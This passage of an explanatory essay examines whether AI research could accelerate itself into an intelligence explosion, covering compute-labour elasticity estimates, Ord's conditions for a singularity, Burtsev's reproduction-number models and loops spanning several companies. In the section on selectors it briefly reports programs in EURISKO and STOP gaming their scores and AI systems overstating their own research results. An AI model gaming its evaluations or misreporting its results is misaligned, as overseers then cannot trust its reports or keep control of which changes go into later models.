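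Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper over that period, while wages did not fall. If companies can easily replace labour with computing, they should have responded by buying much more computing per employee, and they did. The estimate of σ was 2.58, which means a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of computing goes with about 28% more computing per employee.

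But companies may have bought the extra computing because their models were getting bigger and each experiment needed more of it. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, in which the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. This gave a σ of −0.10, which the model doesn't allow, but which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace such experiments at all.

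The data can't distinguish between the two. They consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio that a news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI has since estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Different definitions may explain part of this large gap. A fixed ratio also implies that the number of large experiments never changes, which Whitfill and Wu acknowledge as a weakness.

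Eth and Davidson offer several replies to the objection. More efficient software reduces the computing needed for an experiment of a given size, so the same computers can run more experiments. Abundant AI labour could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, choose the most informative experiments and stop each one as soon as its result is clear. Work on scaffolds and prompts needs little computing. Researchers can also often predict the results of large experiments from small ones. OpenAI, for example, forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing.

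In Whitfill and Wu's second model, if a company uses every efficiency gain to build a more capable model, an experiment at the new model's scale takes as much compute as before. Using small experiments to predict results at that scale multiplies the number of useful tests the company can run, but only once. To escape the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting from ever smaller experiments.

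So the dispute depends on whether important ideas need testing at close to full size. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews in which AI researchers estimated they would work 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing. If that held at every scale, experiment compute would have an exponent of only about 0.2 in a model like Cotra's, less than half the value she uses. These are guesses by people who have never had to work with such a cut, but they suggest a milder bottleneck than Whitfill and Wu's second estimate does.

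Fixed hardware could also make new training methods less useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that better methods bring gains of about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. If so, many future discoveries might help only with more computing than the company has. But researchers may have found such methods because they expected computing to keep growing, and might find different ones if it stopped.

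In practice, AI companies keep adding hardware. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues regard this as a separate feedback loop that is already operating, and it could in principle sustain an acceleration by itself. But it can run only as fast as companies can raise money and build data centres, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

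### Why a singularity needs ever shorter rounds

Jones's equation assumes that every improvement immediately helps produce the next. Real improvements arrive in rounds, and Ord shows that this changes which kinds of growth are possible.

Suppose every round takes six months and squares the capability level. Starting from 2, the level goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 within two years. This is far faster than exponential growth, but the level is still finite at every date, because the loop has completed a finite number of rounds and each has added a finite amount. The same holds for any rate of improvement, as long as rounds can't get shorter than some fixed minimum.

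If the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into a single year. Even if each round adds only one point, the level passes every finite value before the year ends. Ord's theorem gives two conditions for a singularity. The lengths of all the rounds must add up to a finite time, and the gains must add up to infinity. Exceeding one condition by a lot can't make up for narrowly missing the other.

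Rounds can also shorten too slowly to keep the total time finite. If the second round takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, and so on, the total time is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. Hans Moravec found this threshold when he refined Solomonoff's model. There is a singularity if the speed of computers rises with the square of the generation number, but not if it rises only in proportion to that number.

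Ord therefore expects an intelligence explosion to go through several phases. Progress starts at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once rounds can't get any shorter, if each one brings the same percentage gain, growth settles into a much faster exponential. It levels off as the room for improvement runs out.

Several things keep rounds from shrinking towards zero:

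- **Training.** A leading model takes about three months to train. Eth and Davidson point out that a company could use some of its efficiency gains to save time. If training became 30 times as efficient, for instance, it could train a model with ten times as much effective computing in a third of the time. But every gain it spends on speed is one it can't spend on capability.
- **Experiments that build on one another.** More computers let researchers run more tests at once, but if each test depends on the result of the last, the researchers still have to wait.
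- **Evaluation.** To find out whether an agent can work alone for a month, someone may have to let it work for a month. Human review also takes time, and so do safety tests.
- **Manufacturing.** Making chips takes months, and Ord puts the development of a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology at decades.

Agents can rewrite a scaffold much faster than any of this, but Ord expects such loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same.

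Burtsev reaches a similar conclusion with continuous equations that include a delay. In his model, the reproduction number R measures how much further improvement a small improvement produces, much like Fermi's k. If R is 1.5 and improvements take six months to lead to better research, a small advantage can grow by at most a factor of 1.5 every six months. More researchers and money bring growth closer to this maximum but can't raise it.

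### Reliable selectors and new problems

Jones's equation assumes that research produces real improvements. In an actual loop, a selector has to recognise them, and this gets harder as they become rarer. Suppose a loop tries 100 changes per round, and its test passes every real improvement but also 5% of the useless changes. If ten of the changes are real improvements, the loop keeps those ten and four or five useless ones. If only one change in a later round is a real improvement, the loop keeps that one and about five useless ones, so most of the changes it keeps are useless even though none of them exploited a flaw in the test.

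Burtsev's model allows for this. He defines the reproduction number as

R = χa/σ

Here a is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later research, σ (not the elasticity above) is how quickly further progress gets harder, and χ (chi) is the share of the potential gain that survives testing and makes it into the next system. With a = 3 and σ = 2, R is 1.5 if all of the gain gets through but only 0.75 if half does. So a company could lose a self-sustaining loop by evaluating its results badly, even if its models got no worse at research.

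The seven cases suggest that reliable selection conflicts with short rounds. An organism can't fake survival, and a factory can't print a chip that only appears to work, but both tests are slow. EURISKO's ratings and STOP's accuracy scores were quick to compute, but in both systems programs got high scores they didn't deserve. At AI companies, automatic tests quickly reject most failures, but people still decide what goes into the next model, partly because AI systems have overstated their own research results.

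Some selectors are both fast and reliable, such as AlphaEvolve's timing of kernels. Where such tests exist, as in mathematics and much of programming, a loop can run quickly and still select real improvements. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think an acceleration confined to easily checked work is more likely in the near term than a general one. Ord similarly warns that even with unlimited computing, AI could fail to master subjects in which nobody can score the answers.

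A loop also needs problems that it hasn't solved yet. In Avida, people had to supply these problems, and populations ran out of rewards to gain. People also had to supply them in *AutoML-Zero* and in Oh and colleagues' work, where more varied tasks led to better methods. Evolution gets new problems from competition between organisms, although Tierra's hosts and parasites show that competition isn't always enough.

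For AI companies, the corresponding supply is training data. Cunningham and colleagues discuss an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge that most progress in AI methods has really been progress in data. They think that better filtering of web text gives a one-time gain, whereas companies could keep producing new practice problems, which AI could help design. This would bring the supply of problems inside the loop. It would also make the selector more important, because an AI that writes both the problems and the marking scheme can make the same mistake in both.

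### Loops that span several organisations

A company whose own loop falls below the threshold may still be part of a larger loop that exceeds it. Burtsev models organisations that learn from one another, using numbers for how much each one's advances improve its own research and the others' research.

Two companies can sustain a loop together even if neither could alone. Suppose an improvement worth 10 points at either company leads to another 7 points there in the next round and 4 points at its competitor, which copies or builds on it. Without exchange, the gains shrink each round, from 10 points to 7 to 4.9. With exchange, the two companies together gain 11 points in the next round, then 12.1, then 13.3.

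Burtsev compares how long three imaginary arrangements take to get from AI with broad human-level competence to AI far beyond it. Closed laboratories that share little take about six years. An open network takes 2.8 years, although its members put in 20% less effort than the laboratories and none of them could sustain the loop alone. Rival blocs put in 20% more effort than the laboratories but exchange ideas slowly. They reach human-level AI first, then take about four and a half years to get far beyond it. The three arrangements also differ in how long improvements take to spread. Burtsev chose all the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so they are not forecasts.

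Hall and Hanson would both expect a network to outperform a single laboratory. Hall's best example of unlimited improvement was the scientific community rather than any one scientist, and Hanson argued that useful tools come from thousands of small contributions by many people.

How far this applies to AI companies depends on how much they learn from one another. Published papers, shared software and employees who change jobs spread improvements. Secrecy limits this spread, as when Anthropic kept evidence out of METR's published assessment. Nobody has measured how much of one company's progress reaches the others, or how long that takes.
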